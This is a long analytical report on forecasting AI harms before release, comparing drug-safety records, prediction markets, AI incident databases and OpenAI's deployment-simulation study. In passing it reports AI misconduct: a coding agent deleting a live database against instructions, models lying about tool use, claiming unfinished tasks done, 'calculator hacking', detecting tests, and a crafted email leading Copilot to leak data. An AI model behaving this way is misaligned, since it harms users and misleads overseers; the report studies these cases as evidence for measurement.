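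This gives a forecaster something that AI mostly lacks, a base rate from a complete list of releases. About 31% of the drugs had an event within ten years. A forecaster who said 31% for every drug would have had a Brier score of about 0.21. To tell which drugs to hold back, the forecaster would also need features that are visible on the day of approval and go with more events or fewer. Downing and colleagues found five:

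| Feature known at approval | Rate of safety events relative to drugs without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric disease | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic (made from living organisms) | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approved close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

Accelerated approval allows a drug to be sold based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The deadline result is the most interesting one for AI because it concerns the decision rather than the drug. Reviewers short of time may have approved drugs that needed a longer look, or difficult drugs may take until the deadline to review, which would also explain why drugs with quick reviews did well. The ratios don't show which explanation is right.

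The ratios also describe the past, and their intervals are wide. A proper test would apply them to drugs approved after 2010. A safety event is an FDA action, which is not the same as an injury. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether the "right number" of events was coming to light. Psychiatric drugs might have more events because they are more dangerous, or because people watch them more closely.

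The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, and 36 of them (69%) had a later safety action. But 33 of the drugs had new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. By their stricter definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event. A forecast of 25% would look well calibrated under the stricter definition but far too low under the broader one.

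### Predicting the side effects themselves

Doctors can't tell what to look for from a forecast that something will go wrong with a drug. Daluwatte and colleagues, all at the FDA, tried to predict specific side effects from the record of similar drugs. For each of 54 drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, they found comparators, which are drugs already on sale that act in the same way on at least one of the same biological targets (the molecules in the body that a drug works on). There were 213 comparators in all.

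For each of 135 side effects that FDA experts considered a priority, they gave a simple statistical classifier five facts about each comparator:

- whether its label listed the side effect when the new drug was approved
- whether the medical literature had reported the side effect by then
- how similar the two drugs' chemical structures were
- how far their targets overlapped
- how long the comparator had been on sale

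The method predicted a side effect for a new drug if more than 70% of the drug's comparators pointed to it. Daluwatte and colleagues then checked which side effects the FDA had added to the drugs' labels by 2017, four to nine years after approval. The FDA had added 32% of the side effects the method predicted, but these were only 13% of all the additions. When a single comparator was enough for a prediction, the method predicted 43% of the additions, but only 13% of its predictions were right.

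They preferred the strict version because false alarms lead to extra studies and take up reviewers' time. That makes sense for side effects like headaches and rashes. For a model that might help someone attack a power grid, missing the harm before release would be far worse than a false alarm, so a developer would probably want the looser version.

The method predicted 53 side effects well and 56 poorly, and the other 26 were too rare among the 54 drugs to model. It tended to succeed where the link between target and side effect is well understood, as with serotonin syndrome, and to fail on bleeding, some infections and psychiatric effects such as paranoia. It predicted renal failure well but acute kidney injury poorly, although the two are closely related, so the small sample or the wording of labels probably affected the results. Each round of testing held out only ten drugs, and neuroleptic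 malignant syndrome, which counted as well predicted, was on the labels of only two of the 54 drugs.

The classifier learned from the 2017 labels of the other drugs in the sample. A real forecast for a drug approved in 2010, for example, could not have used those labels and might have been less accurate. On the other hand, some of the false alarms may be side effects that the FDA had not yet confirmed. Daluwatte and colleagues describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses and suggest using its predictions as a list of things to monitor after approval, which seems appropriate for this level of accuracy.

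They left out any drug without a comparator, which is their most serious limit for this report. The method therefore cannot predict harm from first-of-a-kind drugs, where a regulator most needs a prediction.

### Can experts forecast what a trial will find?

Specialists may know things that a classifier can't pick up. Several research teams have tested how well specialists predict whether a trial already under way will reach its main goal, usually a benefit to patients. This should be easier than predicting rare side effects. The forecasts are also simple to score, because the investigators define the goal in advance and the result arrives fairly soon.

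*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) asked 137 cancer specialists to each forecast the results of five trials in their own subspecialty. *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response for 3 neurology randomized trials* (Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2020) collected forecasts from 71 neurology experts on three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS (a fatal nerve disease). *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast and blood cancers.

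| Forecasts | Experts' Brier score | Score of a noncommittal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists, individually | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Oncologists, combined | 0.247 | 0.25 |
| Neurology experts, combined: stroke | 0.340 | 0.185 |
| Neurology experts, combined: multiple sclerosis | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Neurology experts, combined: ALS | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Breast and blood cancer specialists, no training | 0.22 | 0.25 |
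| Breast and blood cancer specialists, with training | 0.21 | 0.25 |

(The neurology scores use a variant of the Brier score for outcomes that fall in ordered categories, so a noncommittal forecast does not score 0.25 there.)

The oncologists estimated the base rate fairly well, giving an average probability of 34% when 40% of the trials succeeded, but they couldn't tell which trials would succeed. Given one successful and one unsuccessful trial, an oncologist would have rated the successful one higher 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and the combined forecasts did so 43% of the time. An algorithm trained on base rates scored 0.19, much better than the oncologists.

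The neurology experts were also overconfident. They gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the result, but only 44% of the ranges did. Only 18% of the experts beat the noncommittal forecast. Co-investigators on the trial did no better, and *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that investigators were too optimistic about their own trials.

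Doussau and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Their specialists picked out the successful trial in a pair at least 70% of the time. Some were randomly assigned to practise on five finished trials and see how accurate they had been, but this made no detectable difference. The study deserves more weight than the neurology result because it covers 25 trials, while the neurology result averages only three and can be dominated by one surprise in stroke. Still, the specialists' Brier score of 0.21 is modest. If three trials in ten had succeeded, someone who forecast 30% every time would have got the same score.

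Specialists have some skill at forecasting trials, at least in some fields, but a developer shouldn't assume this skill without testing for it. Skill at forecasting benefits also may not carry over to rare harms, on which experts get much less feedback.

### Betting on drugs

Economists have proposed markets on drug approval, though mainly to help investors. *Sharing R&D Risk in Healthcare via FDA Hedges* (Jørring, Lo and colleagues, 2017) proposes contracts tied to the risk that the FDA rejects a drug. *FDA Hedges* (Brennan, 2017) explains that a company could make its research less risky by buying options that pay a set amount if its drug fails at a given stage. Marginal Revolution's *Hedging FDA Risk?* (2017) describes the information from prices as a benefit and leaks from FDA reviewers and company insiders as a concern. *Food and Drugs Market*, from the prediction-market project Seer,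 comes closest to proposing a replacement for regulators' judgement. It criticises drug authorities as politically controlled and suggests markets on the effects of particular foods and drugs, but it is a sales pitch with little evidence.

No drug regulator appears to use prediction markets or scored probability forecasts to decide on approvals. FDA staff have built a forecasting tool, but to guide monitoring. AI developers who based release decisions on forecasts of harm would therefore be adopting a practice that drug regulators, who have far better data, have not adopted.

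Kalshi, a US prediction-market company, nevertheless launched 13 contracts on trial results and FDA decisions on July 16, 2026, according to Semafor's *Kalshi bets on Wall Street* (2026). Each contract settles on a public document, such as an FDA approval letter or a trial's registered goal, according to Steptoe's *Prediction Markets Meet Pharma*. One covers whether the FDA will approve a multiple myeloma treatment from the drug company Gilead by the end of 2026. Kalshi lists only late-stage trials that have finished enrolling patients, and it checks where traders work.

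Kalshi argues that banks and drug companies already estimate each drug's chances but keep the numbers to themselves, so a public price would inform everybody else. PharmaVoice reported that the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, sees value in letting patients insure themselves against future treatment costs. But the markets are limited to late-stage trials, which tend to involve drugs that people already follow closely, and this weakens the case for the markets. Kalshi plans to add earlier trials and smaller companies.

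Critics worry most about insider trading and tampering. Insider trading on drug trials is an old crime. Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at SAC Capital, got nine years in prison for trading on confidential results from an Alzheimer's trial. Prosecutors said the trades made about $275 million. David Tsai, who runs trials at a biotech company and started a petition against the markets, says a single trial can easily involve more than 100 people. According to Fenwick's *Prediction Markets Are Creating a New Insider Trading Frontier for Biotech*, private companies now face the problem too, because people can bet on a drug even when its maker has no publicly traded shares.

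Tampering is a worse danger than insider trading for anyone who wants to use the prices, because insider trading at least makes the price more accurate, whereas tampering changes the result. In Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'*, Tsai gave the example of a pharmacist with a bet on a cancer drug who alters the speed of an infusion. Kalshi's spokesman replied that the stock market already offers far larger rewards for the failure of a trial. That is a fair point about large listed companies, but Kalshi itself paused a plan for contracts on flight cancellations amid concern that users might try to cause some.

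Even if everyone traded honestly, a market of this kind would forecast the FDA's decision, which is a poor guide to harm. According to Webull's *Kalshi Will Let Traders Bet on FDA Drug Approvals*, each contract pays $1 if the FDA approves the drug and nothing if it doesn't. A rejection for weak evidence of benefit therefore counts the same as one for dangerous side effects. Under Kalshi's terms, a contract also pays out if the FDA grants accelerated approval and later withdraws it. Similarly, a market on whether OpenAI will release GPT-7 by June would provide almost no information about whether GPT-7 is dangerous.

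Other contracts would come closer to forecasting harm. Fenwick writes that one of the largest prediction-market platforms has reportedly considered asking for permission to offer bets on how many side-effect reports a drug accumulates in the FDA's public tally, and on whether the FDA will withdraw a drug by a given date. The tally would be a bad measure of harm because it rises with sales and because patients and doctors can file reports. A trader could try to win a bet by filing more of them. Withdrawals are harder to fake, but three of 222 drugs were withdrawn in more than a decade, so the price would nearly always be close to zero and traders would have little reason to study any particular drug.

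### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug trial randomly gives some patients the drug and others a placebo or an older treatment, so it can measure injuries that the drug causes. AI developers mostly test what a model produces, which is only the first step toward harm. Their tests are cheaper, however, so a developer can run 300,000 test conversations, while hardly any company could try a new drug on 300,000 patients before approval. If an unwanted output never appears in those conversations, the 3/n rule puts its rate below one in 100,000, provided that the test conversations resemble real ones.

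A tablet made in 2017 contains the same compound that the FDA approved in 2010, at a dose printed on the box. An AI model keeps changing after release, and how much customers use it varies enormously. One customer asks it a question a week while another runs thousands of agents. Downing and colleagues found that a typical first safety event for a drug came 4.2 years after approval, and many AI models will have gone out of use by that age.

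The number of uses matters more than the time since release, though, and use of a model can grow much faster than use of a drug. If a harm occurs once in a million uses, the first case takes about 100 days to appear at 10,000 uses a day, while at 10 million uses a day about ten cases occur on the first day. Fast growth therefore brings evidence sooner, but more harm occurs before anyone has reacted.

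The comparison with drugs fails for misuse because attackers, unlike a patient's body, look for ways around safeguards and move to whichever model helps them most. The last model's misuse rate is therefore a much less reliable guide to the next model's than Downing's 31% is for drugs. Opioids, which people misuse on a large scale, are the closest parallel among drugs. The methods used for drugs could work reasonably well for accidents, such as a model giving wrong medical advice or an agent deleting files it should have kept, because usually nobody is trying to cause them.

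Forecasting AI incidents would require a record of outcomes. Drug companies must report serious side effects to the FDA, and the agency's label changes gave both Downing's and Daluwatte's teams a definite outcome to count. The duties to report AI incidents in the European Union and some US states are recent and have not yet produced a comparable record.

Developers of hosted AI models can check their forecasts against actual use much more easily than drug companies can. A drug company cannot see what happens after a patient swallows a tablet, but the developer of a hosted model can log every conversation and could compare a forecast misbehaviour rate with the logs within days of release. The logs don't show what a user did afterwards, and the developer has no logs for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

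Developers can also withdraw a hosted model within minutes, whereas a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. When harms are limited and show up quickly in the logs, a mediocre forecast may be good enough, because the developer can easily correct the mistake. Being able to withdraw a model helps much less when the first incident could be a catastrophe, and doesn't help at all once the weights are public.

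The watch list is probably the easiest idea to borrow. A developer could list what went wrong with earlier models that had similar abilities and access, then search the new model's logs for the same problems from the first day. Like the FDA version, the list would be of little use for a model with no close predecessor, which seems to have been the case with Anthropic's Mythos and cyberattacks in April 2026.

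## Can incident databases settle whether a forecast was right?

AI has no official record comparable to the FDA's label changes, so anyone checking a forecast about a model has to use public databases, which volunteers and software compile mostly from news stories. These databases can settle a forecast about what will appear in them, but they can't show how often a model does harm, which is what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to release it.

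### Four databases

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, covers events in which somebody alleges that an AI system was involved in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Its editors don't judge whether each allegation is true. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the database's total at 1,460 incidents by the middle of 2026. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, so the count depends a good deal on how active a small group is.

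The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor takes clusters of articles from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. A language model then labels each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In early December 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The newest entries labelled as hazards included news coverage of Elon Musk warning that AI could wipe out humanity and of the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes.

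The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its editors collect controversies as well as incidents and include algorithms and automation that many people wouldn't call AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how people respond to incidents, used 1,478 entries from it, compared with 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD monitor.

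MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each one by cause, type of risk and severity. Severity is hard to label even for people. When two experts independently rated ten incidents for the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Whether a forecast about "severe" incidents turns out to be right could therefore depend on who rates them. The total number of incidents is also a poor guide to what a new language model will do, because about half of recent incidents, according to MIT, involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

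### One event, several counts

Suppose that in March a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. Newspapers report it in April, his parents sue in July, and the company settles in January. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally record all of this as one incident, dated March. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it might create three incidents. AIAAIC's editors might enter the story once as an incident, or treat the lawsuit as a controversy about the company. MIT would have the same single record as the AI Incident Database, plus a severity rating.

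Mengesha and colleagues searched two incident databases for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users. The OECD monitor returned 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned 12 entries, which covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, mainly because two entries described very large groups of conversations or chatbots. The count for the same harm in the same year could therefore reasonably be 3, 12, 77 or more than 10,000, depending on the database and what is counted.

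More careful editing would not remove the ambiguity. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm's role began, and it is hard to say when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Editors can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. Popular chatbots raise the same counting problem, because a small error rate can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way.

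Databases also differ on whether an event must harm someone to count as an incident. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, merged 602 candidate reports about AI agents into 487 records and found that a real person or organisation had suffered harm in only 184 of them (38%). In one record, from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In another, from June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. A forecast that Copilot would have no incident that month would be right only if such demonstrations don't count as incidents.

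The 38% can't serve as a base rate for harm either. Actual harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that came from security disclosures or research demonstrations, and in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in the wild or failures without an attacker. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall share would fall even if agents were no safer.

### How events drop out

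Before it can appear in a database, an event has to pass through six stages, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel:

- Detection: someone has to notice the harm. A borrower whom a model has wrongly marked down may only see a refused loan.
- Attribution: someone has to recognise that an AI system failed. This is easy when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian and hard when a caseworker has used a risk score among other evidence.
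- Recording: someone has to write it down, and the record has to survive. Regulated industries keep better records than unregulated ones.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach someone willing to report it. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and governments may suppress terrorism cases.
- Capture: the database has to pick up the report, which is more likely if it appears in English in a large news outlet.
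- Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition.

Differences at each stage compound. Suppose a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user has a 95% chance of passing each stage, while an unfair credit score in a country with few technology reporters has a 50% chance. About 74% of the shocking answers would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the unfair scores. If both harms were equally common, the database would contain 47 times as many shocking answers as unfair scores.

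For the same reason, a well-known developer can look more dangerous than an obscure one with a similar model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with what companies disclose in their filings, notes that databases built from media coverage contain too many cases from large, English-speaking AI companies. If a forecaster correctly predicts more recorded incidents for OpenAI than for a little-known rival, the result may only reflect the greater attention journalists pay to OpenAI.

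### What 148 new entries contained

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists, with dates, the 148 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database's editors added from May through July 2026. They added 108 from November through January, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, and the numbering implies that they added 109 from February through April. Taken at face value, these totals suggest that AI incidents rose by 36% between the February–April and May–July periods.

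Some of the jump came from one research project. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search local coverage for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo. The batch also includes a collection of robotaxi incidents and some older chatbot cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

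Most of the events weren't new, either. Of the 122 entries numbered 1471 to 1592, only 41 are dated between May and July 2026, and one dates back to January 2020. Several notable events involving AI agents happened or drew more coverage in late July, but the editors processed them too late for this batch.

Late entries can change the answer to a forecast question. At least 37 of the new entries are dated 2025, which would raise that year's total from Stanford HAI's 362 to 399. The answer to "Will the AI Incident Database list more than 380 incidents for 2025?" would have been no on Stanford HAI's figures but yes by August. To avoid this, forecasters should specify a dated copy of the database, which the editors make available for download, and leave time for late reports. Mengesha and colleagues allow three months in their software, but all six Kosovo cases dated 2025 would have missed that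 cutoff.

### More harm or more use?

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, from 233 to 362. If use of AI doubled and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%, since 1.55 ÷ 2 is roughly 0.78. If use doubled but the recorded share fell by a quarter, harm per use rose slightly, and if the share grew by half, harm per use fell by almost half. Adding the events dated 2024 and 2025 from those 122 late entries changes the 55% rise to 68% and the 22% fall to 16%.

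Even the doubling is a simplification, because a database that mixes robotaxis with deepfakes has no single measure of use. Mengesha and colleagues therefore begin with a narrow question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They grade each estimate by the evidence behind it:

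1. An authoritative source measures it directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst declines to estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The two trends together place the harm in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
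| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A trend can be classed as "mitigating" even while total harm rises. In the main case study, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. Bad responses increased, but the number of conversations tripled, so the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a 58.6% weight, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

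These estimates are weaker than they look. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the number of users by OpenAI's figure for the share who discuss suicide in a given week, then by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's own tests. The number of conversations cancels out when harm is divided by exposure, so the 44% fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results, extended to every other chatbot. If OpenAI had forecast before releasing GPT-5 that its responses would improve, this estimate could not independently test that forecast. OpenAI chose challenging conversations for its tests, so the 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also count every bad response as harm, whether or not it leads to an injury.

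The method works much better where companies must report incidents. The US road safety agency has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. It recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. This calculation still relies on estimated mileage, but it doesn't require guessing how many crashes the press missed.

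Incident databases are least able to settle forecasts about misuse. Mengesha and colleagues looked for data on AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms but found no source that separated breaches involving AI from the rest. In annual figures from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while the total for the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data, and they left the question unclassified. They also left the question about deepfake scams unclassified.

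Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. This is true, but the Kosovo project shows how easily a bias can change. The OECD's *Event Registry data* provides another example, since it describes a method that the OECD's monitor used only until November 2024. A difference between the monitor's 2024 and 2025 figures could therefore reflect the change in method as well as any change in the world.

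### Which model did it?

A forecast made for a release decision concerns one model, so checking it means linking each incident to that model. To do this properly, an investigator needs a timestamped log showing which version produced the output, what instructions the product added, which tools the model could use and which safeguards were on. The investigator also needs evidence that someone acted on the output. To show that the new release made a difference, the investigator should run the same inputs through the previous version and see whether it does the same thing.

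News reports rarely name the model version involved in an incident. The titles in Atherton's list usually name a product such as ChatGPT or Grok, or mention only "purportedly AI-generated" images. Incident 1569, about a California man's delusions, is an exception because its title names GPT-4o. When a report names only ChatGPT, the date of the conversation doesn't establish the version, because ChatGPT's default model changes and some users choose another one. If someone downloads and reposts a deepfake, it may be impossible to identify the tool that made it.

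Agents make the question even harder to settle because the model is only part of the system. Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as combinations of the model's behaviour, its credentials, its tools and the untrusted content it reads. They flagged 113 of their 487 records because the AI's causal role was debatable. Developers have better evidence, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incident reports that stay inside a company.

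A forecaster can partly get around this by asking about incidents involving a product, such as ChatGPT, in the 90 days after a new model becomes its default. That question is easier to resolve, but it also counts harms from older models that users can still choose, and harms that would have happened anyway.

### What companies must report

Laws could eventually provide a better record, but as of November 2025, AI incident reporting had not yet begun on a wide scale, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Mengesha and colleagues describe the main legal duties as they stood in May 2026.

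| Law | Who reports | What counts | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state, with no duty to publish |
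| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state, with no duty to publish |

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the EU's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can be an indirect cause, so a chatbot's part in a suicide could count. The definition probably excludes most of the 19 entries in Atherton's list about fabricated citations and similar errors in formal records. Mengesha and colleagues think it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

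The EU's rules don't require anyone to combine the reports or publish them. Regulators could use the reports to score forecasts in private, but outsiders could do so only if an authority or a company chose to release enough detail. A regulator could provide that detail without naming victims or revealing security holes by publishing a quarterly count of incidents for each model, along with the definition of an incident and the number of reports still under investigation. Even then, a company that looked harder for incidents might report more of them than a careless competitor.

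### Companies' own records

Developers already publish some evidence voluntarily, in threat reports that describe people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI and Google have reported attempts to use ChatGPT and Gemini for phishing, malware and influence operations, and in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack carried out with minimal human involvement. These accounts are useful to forecasters because the companies can see what the attackers asked for, which a journalist usually can't.

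They are much less useful for measuring how common misuse is. Anthropic's safeguards team gave Verizon data on 793 confirmed offenders from March 2025 to February 2026. That count might well rise if the company hired more investigators, and it leaves out attackers who went undetected or used an open-weight model. A developer also decides which cases to publish, so a forecast of the number of cases in its next threat report would partly be a forecast of that decision.

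Usage logs are better than incident databases for checking a misbehaviour rate, and they also record which version produced each response. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users by December, that is roughly 1.3 million people a week. Mengesha and colleagues found only 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for the whole year.

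OpenAI cautions that such rare events are hard to measure and that small changes in method can greatly change the result. It published some figures only as graphs or relative changes. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026. Logs would be far more convincing if the developer chose the measurement method before release and let an outside auditor carry out the measurement.

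### Two questions about GPT-7

Someone could resolve this question about GPT-7, the hypothetical model in Abaluck's proposal: "In the 90 days after general release, will GPT-7 encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in more than 5% of US ChatGPT conversations in which the user expresses suicidal intent?" Before release, OpenAI and an outside auditor would publish the rules for selecting and grading conversations. On day 90 the auditor would draw 10,000 qualifying conversations at random from the logs. If the true rate were near 5%, the sampling error would be about 0.4 percentage points either way, so only a very close result would be in doubt. Grading errors could be larger, so the auditor should check a portion of the grades by hand.

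Anyone could check whether a copy of the AI Incident Database from a given date contains an incident naming GPT-7. But the database could not replace the auditor, because a single lawsuit might be enough to produce such an entry, and GPT-7 might not be named if reporters had written "ChatGPT" instead.

The following question is much closer to what a regulator would want to know, but it could not be resolved: "Will releasing GPT-7 increase the number of large banks that suffer data breaches through AI-enabled attacks over the following year?" No public source separates these breaches from others, attackers don't announce which model they used, and banks tend to deal with failed attacks privately. Even a perfect count of breaches would not show how many would have happened if OpenAI had not released GPT-7.

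## How well do pre-release tests predict misbehaviour in ordinary use?

An auditor could resolve the self-harm question about GPT-7 because it is about a misbehaviour rate in the developer's own logs. OpenAI has made and scored forecasts of such rates for real models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call deployment simulation. They replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, counted the bad replies, and used the count to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of about two of the real rate, but overall they were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

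Ordinary safety tests aren't designed to forecast misbehaviour after release. Testers write or pick prompts that are likely to make a model fail, so models fail far more often in these tests than in everyday use. Testers can also test only for problems they have thought of, and models can often detect that they are being tested.

### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 while its customers are still using GPT-5.2. The simulation has five steps:

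1. Sample past conversations with GPT-5.2 at random, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Add anything new to the list, fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to count each kind, and record the resulting rates as forecasts.
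5. After release, run the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

If the grader finds harassment in 36 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is 36 per 100,000 replies. The simulation covers a single reply, so it misses whatever the user and the model would have done next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

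### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period covering the releases of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. The grader, a GPT-5 model, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or sexual material. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the output of a tool.

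Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates for March 12 to 26. The main results use the April forecasts, which nobody could have tuned to fit the outcomes. However, anyone deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

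Two simpler methods served as baselines for the simulation. One was OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other used the previous model's rate of each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.

### Which way the rates moved

A developer would first want to know whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the old one. The real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

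Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change each time. Without these three cases, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts score seven out of ten. But it seems fair to count them as misses, because extremist content rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

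The 92% figure has a different weakness. It covers changes that turned out to be large, but before release a developer knows only which changes the simulation expects to be large. In the figures that Williams and colleagues list for disallowed content, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is a better guide to how far a developer could trust a warning, and it is still a good result. When the real change was smaller than 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right in only 8 of 14 cases, which is close to chance.

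### Why a correlation of 0.91 was not enough

Across 60 category-release pairs, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. However, Williams and colleagues found no support for their main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

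| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

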